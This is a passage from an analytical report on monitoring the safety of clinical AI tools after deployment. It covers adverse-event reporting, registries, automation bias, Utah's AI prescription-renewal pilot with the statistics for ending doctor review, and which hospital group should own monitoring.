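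|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(Babic and colleagues give the second figure for AI devices as 73%, but their own counts, 610 of 943 reports, come to 65%.)

Missing location data is especially damaging for AI, because without it nobody can see that a tool is failing in some places and not in others. Makers could not always supply missing information later. In one case, the user of a glucose meter refused to help with troubleshooting, and the company wrote that it had too little information to investigate.

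Babic and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 943 events the AI caused, and they doubt that the reports support reliable conclusions about the safety of AI devices. A device that contains AI also contains ordinary hardware and software that can fail. In 2024, Jessica Handley, Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health read 429 FDA reports on AI devices and judged that 108 (25%) might have involved the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The share of reports in their sample that involved the AI could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%.

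Better forms would narrow that range, but some AI failures don't fit a device report. Babic and colleagues note that drift, bias and poor performance in a new population are hard to describe as a "malfunction". Suppose a sepsis score misses 30% of cases in older patients and 60% in younger ones. People who file incident reports see one patient at a time, and no single missed case proves that the score is faulty. The fault only appears when someone compares hundreds of patients.

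### Pooling performance data

A registry can make that comparison, because participating hospitals send it routine data on every use of a tool, including those where nothing went wrong. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI. Sites send the AI's result for each scan, information from the radiologist's final report, and details such as the type of scanner and the patient's age. They can then compare their results with those of other sites.

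Suppose a hospital scans 20 patients with a brain bleed each month and its image reader normally misses two of them. An update doubles that to about four. Even without the update, the hospital would see four or more misses in roughly one month out of seven by chance, so a month with four misses is weak evidence that the reader has got worse. In a registry of 100 such hospitals, misses would rise from about 200 a month to about 400, which chance could not explain. If misses doubled at only one hospital, its staff would look for a local cause, such as a new scanner.

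A registry of this kind treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer, but radiologists are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist overlooks it too, the registry records a success because the two agree. If the patient returned to hospital two days later, that would appear in an incident report, if at all. Registries also need structured results that computers can compare, which is fairly easy for "bleed" or "no bleed" but much harder for a page of notes from an AI scribe.

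### A workable division of labour

According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), a call for evidence by Britain's MHRA drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a call, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion.

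The commission set up by the MHRA published its recommendations on 10 September in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). It recommends dividing responsibility among makers, hospitals, professionals and regulators. Contracts would state which risk controls each side provides. Makers would report on performance more regularly, including when it deteriorates, and could face fines for breaking the law. The commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme and more information sharing, according to HTN. The government has not yet said which recommendations it will adopt.

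The table below shows one way to divide the work, based on what each body can see and what it has the power to do.

| Who | Main job | What they should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or clinic | Check the tool's output, keep the logs and stop the tool if necessary | Events and near misses, with the tool's name and version |
| Vendor | Look for the same fault at other customers, and correct it | Notice of updates, known faults and affected versions |
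| Registry | Compare performance across sites | Unusual changes, to the sites and the vendor |
| Device regulator | Make the manufacturer correct or withdraw an unsafe device | Recalls and safety notices |
| National safety centre | Find patterns across products and settings, set definitions, and accept events that no regulator covers | Warnings and advice on safer practice |

Some events are the concern of both a device regulator and a safety centre. For example, after an update, image-reading software might start to miss small bleeds on head CTs from one make of scanner. A man who has fallen off a ladder might then wait four hours because the software did not flag his scan, and be left with permanent weakness in one arm.

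Suppose an AI tool that marks urgent head scans misses a bleed, and the patient is injured after the unmarked scan waits four hours to be read. The hospital goes back to reading head scans in order of arrival, saves the logs and reports the injury to the maker, which has to tell the FDA. The FDA can then make sure the maker corrects the software everywhere, but it is unlikely to ask why the scan waited so long, since the hospital's queue is not part of the device. The safety centre can investigate the wait. Radiologists may have come to treat "unmarked" as "not urgent", which would endanger patients wherever a tool sometimes misses bleeds. The centre could advise every hospital to set a maximum wait for unmarked scans, whichever product it uses.

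In this case, each body may assume the other is dealing with it, or both may count the same man and report two injuries. A shared case number would prevent the double count. The regulator should lead on the software and the centre on how hospitals use it. American hospitals need to file two reports, because a confidential report to a patient safety organisation does not satisfy their legal duty to report a device injury.

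Suppose an independent family doctor in the United States uses a general-purpose chat tool to draft a visit note, which omits the patient's penicillin allergy. Weeks later, an emergency department gives the patient amoxicillin. The FDA's reporting rules cover neither the chat tool nor the doctor's office, and the VA's centre covers only veterans' care. The practice has never joined a patient safety organisation. The hospital may belong to one, but nobody there knows about the chat tool.

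In England, both the practice and the patient could at least record the event with the national service, whether or not the tool is a device. An American centre would likewise need to accept reports from small practices and patients. It would also need a field for the tool's name on its reporting form, and someone to ask why a known allergy was missing from a patient's record. It could not order the chat tool's maker to change anything, but it could tell doctors across the country that notes drafted this way sometimes omit allergies, and that they should ask the patient again before prescribing.

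## What must replace human review when it is removed

The family doctor who signed the note that omitted the penicillin allergy missed the error, but had a chance to catch it. Some services now plan for autonomous operation, in which AI output takes effect without anyone checking each case. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is a well-documented example. Its contract specifies how many patients doctors must check before they can stop checking each case, but not how safe the AI must be by then.

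### What a reviewer does

Suppose an AI agent recommends renewing a woman's blood pressure tablets, and a doctor reads the recommendation before it goes to the pharmacy. The woman has recently become pregnant and the drug could harm the baby, so the doctor refuses. The refusal stops one error and leaves a record of the disagreement. Enough of these records give an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If the doctor had approved the renewal, the name on the prescription would have established who was responsible for it.

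When doctors no longer review the AI's prescriptions, a wrong one can reach the patient without anyone recording a disagreement. A dashboard that counts disagreements would then make the AI appear to improve just as its errors began to reach patients. It also becomes less clear who is responsible. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said the courts had not yet worked out whether the company behind the AI takes over the signing doctor's responsibility.

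A single replacement is unlikely to do everything human review did. Checking a random sample of renewals a month later can give an error rate, but that is too late to protect the woman. A rule that blocks the drug for anyone who might be pregnant would protect her, but it would not detect other errors.

### How well people catch AI errors

How much a health system loses depends on how good the check was. Experiments on automation bias suggest that it is often poor.

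Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each in a standard category for suspicion of cancer. The researchers gave them a suggestion for each image, supposedly from AI, and had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

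Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors were offered accurate advice in every case, and the other half were offered advice with planted errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Explanations of the AI's output also gave little protection in the trial of 457 clinicians described earlier.

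The advice in these tests was wrong in a quarter to a half of the cases, and a clinic would soon stop using a tool that was wrong that often. Reviewers may do worse when errors are rare, since a doctor who has just approved 300 correct renewals has little reason to check the next one carefully. In the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, which provide some evidence from real care, clinicians kept 42% of the harmful AI recommendations out of their final notes.

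If reviewers miss half the errors, removing them reduces safety less than it seems to. But health systems also use reviewers' agreement with the AI as evidence that review can stop, and doctors who tend to go along with the AI will agree with it at a high rate whether or not it is right. A health system could reduce this problem by having some reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. It could also plant a few known errors, blocked from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many the reviewers catch.

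Some hospitals may be letting oversight lapse without deciding to. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live is too strong, because a study of a tool's accuracy could easily leave out who oversees it. Yesil also does not name the review, so it is hard to judge how its researchers chose the 12 studies. Still, the finding is consistent with the surveys in which more hospitals tested tools before use than monitored them afterwards.

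### Retinal screening without a reader

For years, one kind of imaging service has given patients results without needing a clinician to read the images first. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff in a primary care office take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

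The main safety evidence is a trial conducted before the FDA's decision. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert readers who had more detailed images. Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 198 had disease that required referral, and the software detected 173 (87%). It cleared 581 people, 25 of whom (4.3%) should have been referred.

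The error rate is more acceptable than it looks because diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly and the 25 were due another test within a year. Many people with diabetes skip eye examinations altogether, so some would otherwise have had no test. The researchers also set pass marks for the trial in advance, including 85% for sensitivity. A single trial cannot show that the software still performs as well in ordinary offices years later, but an office that keeps the photographs can ask an expert to reread a sample at any time.

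Prescription renewal has few of these advantages. The AI has to handle 192 drugs and the many conditions they treat. Doctors often disagree about whether to renew, and some mistakes can hurt a patient within days.

### The Utah pilot

Utah's AI office can temporarily waive state rules so a company can test a product. The office signed a contract with Doctronic in October 2025, and Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026.

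A patient proves who they are, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions from Doctronic's chatbot about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

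The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the signed contract despite its title, sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
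| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

News reports differ on what the 250 refers to. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) described it as the first 250 prescriptions. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic was requiring doctors to review the first 250 in each class of drug. Under the contract, it is 250 patients across the whole pilot. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 for each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Doctronic may choose to review that many, but the contract doesn't require it to.

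Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases, while the contract requires doctors to review every case. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the contract may not reflect the current plan.

The results published in May cover the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They thought the AI was right to escalate 69% of the cases it passed on and overcautious with the rest. Overall, the reviewing doctor agreed with the AI's choice in about 85% of requests.

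The best figure for renewals is 91%, though two higher ones have circulated. Fierce Healthcare explains the first, 97%, as the share of recommended renewals that either the first doctor or a second one found appropriate. The second doctor looked at cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The other figure comes from a state spokesperson, who told Axios that more than 99% of the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' own. In the contract, the figure of 99.2% comes from a Doctronic study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video visits, not renewals.

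Even that figure comes from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If so, much of the 9% could reflect ordinary differences between doctors.

### The licensing board's objection

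On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after patients could use it. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may have developed a side effect, started another drug, or come to need a different dose. Without that reassessment, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

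The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care." It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that Doctronic had to report monthly, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. It also said phase two would begin only after "consistent safety" in phase one, which makes 250 patients a minimum.

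This was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it did not address the board's main concern about renewals without a doctor's oversight. The state has not published a definition of consistent safety. The contract lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum for Doctronic.

The board's concerns had some effect. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed asking patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban about bleeding before each refill, with a doctor taking over if they answered yes to any question. By July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026). The AI office and the board have also set up a joint working group.

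Another weakness the memorandum addresses is that the AI does not normally see the patient's health record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not a failing kidney or a note last month to stop the drug. The office considered requiring access to the record but decided that Doctronic should only encourage it, partly because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also reasoned that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum calls for a recent blood test before patients can keep refilling chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and for current laboratory values for patients on apixaban. The list evidently did not exclude every drug that needs such monitoring.

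About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the doctors had disagreed, Doctronic's analysis rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. The 12-month contract expired on 24 October 2026 and allowed one extension of up to a year.

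Utah has gone further with other companies. In October it approved Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots, including Doctronic, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

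### What 250 clean reviews can establish

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a run of 250 good cases can happen by luck. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

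Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

| Reviews with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | About 1,200 |
| 350 (if phase two checks only 10%) | 0.85% | About 850 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two, as in the contract) | 0.24% | About 240 |

These are upper limits, and the real number could be close to zero. But someone deciding whether to stop checking after 250 patients can't rule out 1,000 serious errors in the next 100,000 renewals.

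The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the AI passes 28% of the requests to a doctor, only about 180 will be renewals the AI would have issued alone, which raises the limit from 1.2% to about 1.7%. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch half, the limit doubles.

The upper limit on the error rate is far higher for individual drugs. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 reviews come to 1.3 per drug. One clean review of a drug is consistent with an error rate of up to 95%, and two with a rate of up to 78%. Even 1,250 reviews come to six or seven per drug, which is consistent with a rate of nearly 40%. In practice, a few common drugs will account for most of the reviews, so doctors may never review a renewal of some rarer drugs before the AI starts renewing them on its own. To bring the limit below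 1% for every drug, doctors would have to review about 300 renewals of each without finding an error, or more than 57,000 in total.

This is too strict in one way, because drugs have a lot in common. An AI that handles lisinopril well will probably also handle enalapril well, since the two are closely related. But 100 good renewals of vitamin D are little evidence that the AI can handle apixaban, where it has to find out whether the patient has been bleeding. Grouping drugs by how they can cause harm would be a reasonable compromise. Meeting the 1% limit in each of ten groups would take about 3,000 clean reviews in total.

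The calculation applies only to the version of the AI that the doctors reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its escalations overcautious. The doctors may well be right, but the extra approvals would be cases that the AI had previously left to a doctor, and clean reviews of easier cases provide little evidence about how it would handle them.

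### The case for removing review

Delay also harms patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription, though his company sells renewals and so has an interest in a high figure. All but five of Utah's counties have areas that are short of primary care doctors. New patients in large American cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment, according to survey data in Medical Economics (2026). A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may go without them for that long.

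Ordinary prescription renewal is also less careful than the licensing board's letter implies. In many practices, a covering doctor who has never met the patient approves refill requests from a queue with little review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency supply of many drugs, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. An AI that asks every patient about side effects, allergies and new drugs may be more thorough than a doctor who has already handled dozens of requests that evening.

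Software can outperform the human check in imaging too. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested commercial software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, with specialist radiologists as the reference. The software flagged 99% of the abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' own reports had mentioned an abnormality in 72% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hospitals' radiologists, who may leave harmless findings out of their reports. The software was also cautious and would have cleared only 120 patients (8%) without a radiologist. Still, a hospital might gain very little by having a tired reader recheck those 120.

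Cost may be the best argument for removing human review in Utah. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, and $39 for a video visit with a Doctronic doctor. If a doctor costs the company $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal, the check alone costs $5, so the company would have to charge more, lose money or stop checking.

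Most of the benefits to patients do not depend on removing the doctor. In phase one, patients already get a low price and a chatbot that works at any hour, and Doctronic has Utah doctors on call at all times. If a doctor approves the request within the hour, a patient who would otherwise wait 26 days loses almost nothing. Removing the doctor mainly saves the doctor's time, which would matter much more at 100,000 renewals a year than at 250. The state does not yet have strong evidence on benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

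### The case for keeping it

A renewal that looks routine can still be wrong. Alan Smith, the licensing board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' medical history or situation has often changed when they come back after six months. The American College of Physicians made the same point in a letter to the board, adding that a refill request can be when somebody notices that a condition is getting worse. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that doctors also use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in for other care. Patients could miss those visits even if an AI renewed every prescription correctly.

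A doctor can use information that the chatbot never asked for. The memorandum compares the chatbot to emergency doctors and pharmacists, who also work from limited records, but concedes that they can at least see the patient and that missing information matters most in long-term illness. For a patient taking lisinopril, for example, a pharmacist can measure blood pressure and Doctronic's AI cannot (Drug Topics, 2026). This supports a visit or a blood pressure reading more strongly than it supports review by a remote doctor who reads only the chatbot's summary. Even remote review is more than a formality, though, because the reviewers in Utah asked for more information in 9% of the recommended renewals.

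Out of 100,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 72,000 renewals. Based on the published figures, a reviewing doctor would want more information before approving about 6,500 of these, and in about 2,200 of those cases a second doctor would not find the renewal appropriate either. Most of those patients would probably come to no harm, since Doctronic rated the disagreements as low-risk. But in phase three, the AI would issue nearly all of these renewals without a doctor reviewing them first.

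Doctors who oppose removing human review also have a financial interest, because refills lead to visits they can bill for. John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk "any time clinical decisions are made without appropriate physician oversight." The retinal software is a counterexample, or at least suggests that oversight doesn't require a doctor to review every case. Whyte's objection is much stronger against ending review after 250 patients than against ever ending it.

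### The replacements and their gaps

The contract already contains a version of most of the safeguards that could take over from a reviewer. Each leaves something uncovered.

A **random retrospective audit** replaces the data that reviewers used to produce. Phase three's 5% sample would be large enough to estimate an overall error rate, since it would include 5,000 of every 100,000 renewals. It is less likely to catch a fault that affects few people. If an update led the AI to ignore one drug interaction and 20 patients were affected, a 5% sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have an 88% chance. By the time the audit found the fault, the patients might have been taking the combination for weeks. The sample should therefore be larger for blood thinners than for vitamins, and larger still after an update.

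An auditor who reads only the chatbot's conversation will also miss what the patient did not mention. If a woman forgets to say that another doctor stopped her tablets, the conversation looks fine and the auditor approves it. For part of the sample, somebody needs to get the health record or phone the patient.

**Outcome follow-up** can find such cases because it starts with what happened to patients. Doctronic must report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware." But a man who has a stomach bleed on apixaban will go to an emergency department, which has no reason to tell Doctronic. The company or the state could instead contact patients after 30 days and search hospital records for admissions.

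The results would need a comparison group, since some people on these drugs end up in hospital however they renew their prescriptions. If 1% of 5,000 patients would normally go into hospital within three months, the state should expect about 50 admissions. Sixty admissions might mean the AI had harmed ten people, but chance alone would produce 60 or more about one time in eleven. Follow-up is therefore better at detecting a large increase in harm, or finding individual cases to investigate, than at ruling out a small increase.

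**Escalation rules** are the only replacement here that can bring in a doctor before the drug reaches the patient. They work when someone has foreseen the problem and the patient answers accurately. A rule that sends every patient with black stools to a doctor will catch some bleeding, but not in patients who don't think to mention the symptom or who deny it to get the tablets. Pharmacists can also escalate cases, though a busy pharmacist may assume that the AI has already checked. The escalation rate is worth monitoring because a sudden fall from 28% to 15% could mean that a rule had stopped working.

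**Automated checks** can cover every renewal. The contract provides for a language model that reviews all conversations, along with alerts for dangerous drug interactions. Fixed-rule software is more dependable than a language model for anything a rule can express, such as refusing to renew a drug that is no longer on the list. A second language model may miss the same errors as the first, and neither can account for a laboratory result that nobody has supplied. Doctronic runs these checks on its own product, which is a reason for someone outside the company to test them with planted errors. An outside team has already tried to misuse the system and found potential weaknesses, although the state judged that these weaknesses posed little risk to typical users.

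The contract has no **stop threshold**, a point at which the state must act. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but an official would have to make that decision under pressure, while patients depend on the service and the company disputes the figures.

### When to end review and when to restore it

A sounder plan would end review for one group of drugs at a time, and require more reviews without a serious error for drugs where an error could do more harm. A state that would accept one serious error in 100 vitamin renewals needs about 300 reviews without one. If it would accept only one in 1,000 for blood thinners, it needs about 3,000, and it may reasonably decide to have a doctor keep checking those. Reviewers from outside the company should judge at least some of the cases without seeing the AI's answer. The count should start again when a change to the AI could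 affect its decisions, including a change that makes it escalate fewer cases.

The conditions for restoring review should be just as definite. After one serious error caused by the AI, renewals for that group of drugs could again require review before issue until investigators find the reason. Smaller problems need a statistical limit. For example, if two doctors both normally decline to approve 3% of sampled renewals, a monthly sample of 200 would contain about six such refusals. Fourteen would be very unlikely by chance and could trigger a return to review. Missing data should also restore review, so that a company that skips an audit is not treated as if it had passed.

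Restoring review also requires enough doctors to do it. At 100,000 renewals a year and five minutes each, checking every case would take about 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of four or five people. A company that has let its reviewers go could not replace them immediately, and patients would run out of medicine while it recruited. It would need either an agreement with a medical group that can step in at short notice or a rule limiting the service to the number of patients its remaining doctors could check.

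## Who should own the monitoring

In most American hospitals that use predictive AI, several people or groups share responsibility for evaluating it. This can bring in the right expertise, but when a sepsis score stops sending alerts, everyone may assume somebody else is checking. A health system can reduce that risk by assigning each monitoring task to one named person and making one executive accountable for all of the monitoring.

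### Who evaluates the tools now

The best figures on how hospitals oversee these tools come from a national hospital survey, reported by the federal health IT office in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, three-quarters of hospitals reported that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, according to HIT Consultant. The most common answer was a committee or task force (66%), and 60% named division or department leaders. These two figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% of hospitals named both.

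These answers concern only evaluation. A hospital could truthfully name a committee that looked at each tool once, before buying it. The figures don't show who investigates an injury or who can switch a tool off. They cover predictive tools such as sepsis scores, not ambient scribes or chat tools.

It is harder to find out how often nobody is responsible, because few hospitals would want to admit it in a survey. Joyce and colleagues write that hospitals often lack clear accountability for individual tools. That fits the interviews described earlier, which found that most institutions monitored their AI ad hoc.

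Small hospitals probably have the largest gaps in monitoring. Healthcare Dive reports that 86% of hospitals belonging to a health system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones. *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* adds that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to check accuracy and bias on their own data. Independent hospitals are therefore less likely to have a sepsis score, and those that do are less likely to know how well it works on their own patients.

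### Six possible owners

A hypothetical case in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, is useful for comparing the candidates. A nurse, Ms Dee, works at a hospital that uses an AI tool called VitalSign to detect sepsis. Every 15 minutes it scans 60 factors in each patient's record, and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk is 25% or higher. Before VitalSign, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift by observation and with a simpler calculator.

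Suppose the hospital dropped its old screening once VitalSign was running. The tool puts a patient, Mr Park, at 20% risk, so no alert appears, and he gets antibiotics hours late. Whoever owns the monitoring should be able to find out whether this was bad luck or whether the tool is missing many patients like him. To do that, the owner needs access to data, the expertise to interpret it, and enough staff time. The owner also needs the authority to stop the tool and some independence from the people who promoted it.

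The table gives a rough idea of how each candidate would usually do on these tests, though hospitals differ.

| Candidate | Access to data | Expertise | Authority to stop the tool | Independence | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual clinician | Own patients only | Clinical | Can ignore it but not switch it off | Fairly high | Almost none |
| IT department or chief AI officer | Logs, versions and outputs | Technical | Can switch it off | Low if the same team promoted it | Some |
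| Patient safety department | Incident reports and medical records | Investigation, but rarely AI | Usually has to ask | High | Little to spare |
| Clinical department using the tool | Own patients and daily use | Clinical, including how staff use the tool | Can stop using it | Low if it asked for the tool | Little to spare |
| Supplier | Potentially every customer's outputs, but few outcomes | The most technical knowledge | Can withdraw or repair it everywhere | Lowest | Plenty, if it chooses to pay |
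| Board | What managers send it | General | Complete, but it meets too rarely | Fairly high | A few hours a quarter |

Ms Dee is the only candidate at the bedside, and she may notice that Mr Park looks ill whatever his score is. Medicine also has a long tradition of holding the treating clinician responsible. A speaker on a panel of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, said physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. VA's leaders took a similar view of their chat tools.

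But Ms Dee cannot know how many patients on other wards scored 20% and turned out to have sepsis. She may not be able to check the tool's inputs either. The AMA gives the example of software that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a brief in JAMA Health Forum that calls the physician's position "no-win", because hospitals expect doctors to rely on opaque tools and still be fully accountable for the outcome. Clinicians should report what they see, but they cannot monitor a tool from their own patients alone.

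The IT department holds the logs and can turn VitalSign off in minutes. It is also the candidate most likely to notice if alerts stop altogether. But it would miss Mr Park's case, because the software is not supposed to send an alert at a score of 20%. A chief AI officer may also have a stake in the result. At VA, the teams that led the work on AI in health care also encouraged staff to use the chat tools.

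The ward's leaders know that nurses no longer screen every patient at the start of a shift, a change that would not appear in the logs or an incident report. They could bring the screening back the same day. But they also decided to drop it, and they may be slow to conclude that this was a mistake.

Patient safety staff have no such stake. They already investigate harm on every ward, and they would investigate a late antibiotic the same way whoever had bought the software. But they depend on reports and records, and few of them are trained to judge whether a prediction model is well calibrated. A hospital that wants them to oversee AI has to give them a specialist and access to the logs. It also has to invite them to the meetings, which VA's AI teams did not do.

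The supplier may see the same version of a tool at work in hundreds of hospitals, and only the supplier can repair it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to find. This is a good argument for making suppliers look for technical faults, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest of the monitoring to them. The maker of VitalSign would not know that Mr Park got his antibiotics late unless the hospital told it, and it would then have to announce a failure of its own product. If the hospital chose the 25% limit itself, the supplier might reasonably say that nothing was wrong with the software.

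The board can overrule every executive and pay for the monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes governance of predictive models as an emerging priority for boards. Board members can insist on hearing about VitalSign from someone other than the person who bought it, though they will not read alert logs themselves.

A hospital doesn't need to give all of the monitoring work to a single owner. If it had to choose one, the patient safety department would be the best choice, because lending that department a data analyst is easier than making the tool's promoters independent.

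### Two teams for each tool

Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have a deployment team, which introduces and runs it, and a governance team, which checks the deployment team's work. If possible, no one should sit on both. The deployment team includes the clinical owner, whom they call the business owner or champion, and the technical owner. A hospital that buys its software still needs its own technical owner, and some hospitals give the job to someone in IT.

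Before launch, the deployment team lists the ways the tool could hurt patients, supplies test results, and proposes how to monitor it. The team also names the people who will put safeguards in place, review results and safety events, manage updates, and make final safety decisions. The governance team decides what else it needs to know, can propose changes to the plan, and reports to the AI governance body, the committee that approves AI tools.

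With VitalSign, the governance team could have asked what would happen to patients who scored just under 25%. If the deployment team had no answer, the governance team could have recommended that nurses keep the old screening for the first six months. The deployment team might well have missed this, since a ward that wants an AI tool partly to save nurses' time has little reason to propose keeping the old screening.

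The division is less clear after launch. Joyce and colleagues let each health system decide which team tracks performance and investigates safety events, as long as it makes the responsibility clear. That is too permissive, because a deployment team that investigates its own tool is judging a project it argued for, and its budget may depend on the findings. It makes sense for the deployment team to do the routine measurement, because it understands the tool, but the governance team should see the raw results and lead any investigation of harm.

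Duke Health comes close to this because its AI clinical reviewer, not the tool's owners, records the cause of a flagged event. An owner can then explain why the alert limit was 25% without also deciding whether that limit caused the event.

A well-designed approval process does not guarantee this kind of follow-up. At Bryan Health in Nebraska, five groups assess proposed tools, covering clinical matters, IT and security, legal compliance, quality, and data analytics. But when Joyce and colleagues described Bryan's plans for monitoring tools after launch, their examples were value and return on investment. Those measures help a hospital decide whether to keep paying for VitalSign, but they would not show what happened to Mr Park.

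### England's clinical safety officer

England relies more on a named clinician, the clinical safety officer. The software's maker and the organisation using it must each appoint one. If an AI scribe starts to omit allergies, the general practice's officer should have a counterpart at the maker to contact, whose job is to take the problem seriously.

This arrangement provides strong clinical expertise. It can also provide independence if the officer is not leading the AI project. A doctor who has spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt an AI scribe should not decide whether its remaining risks are acceptable.

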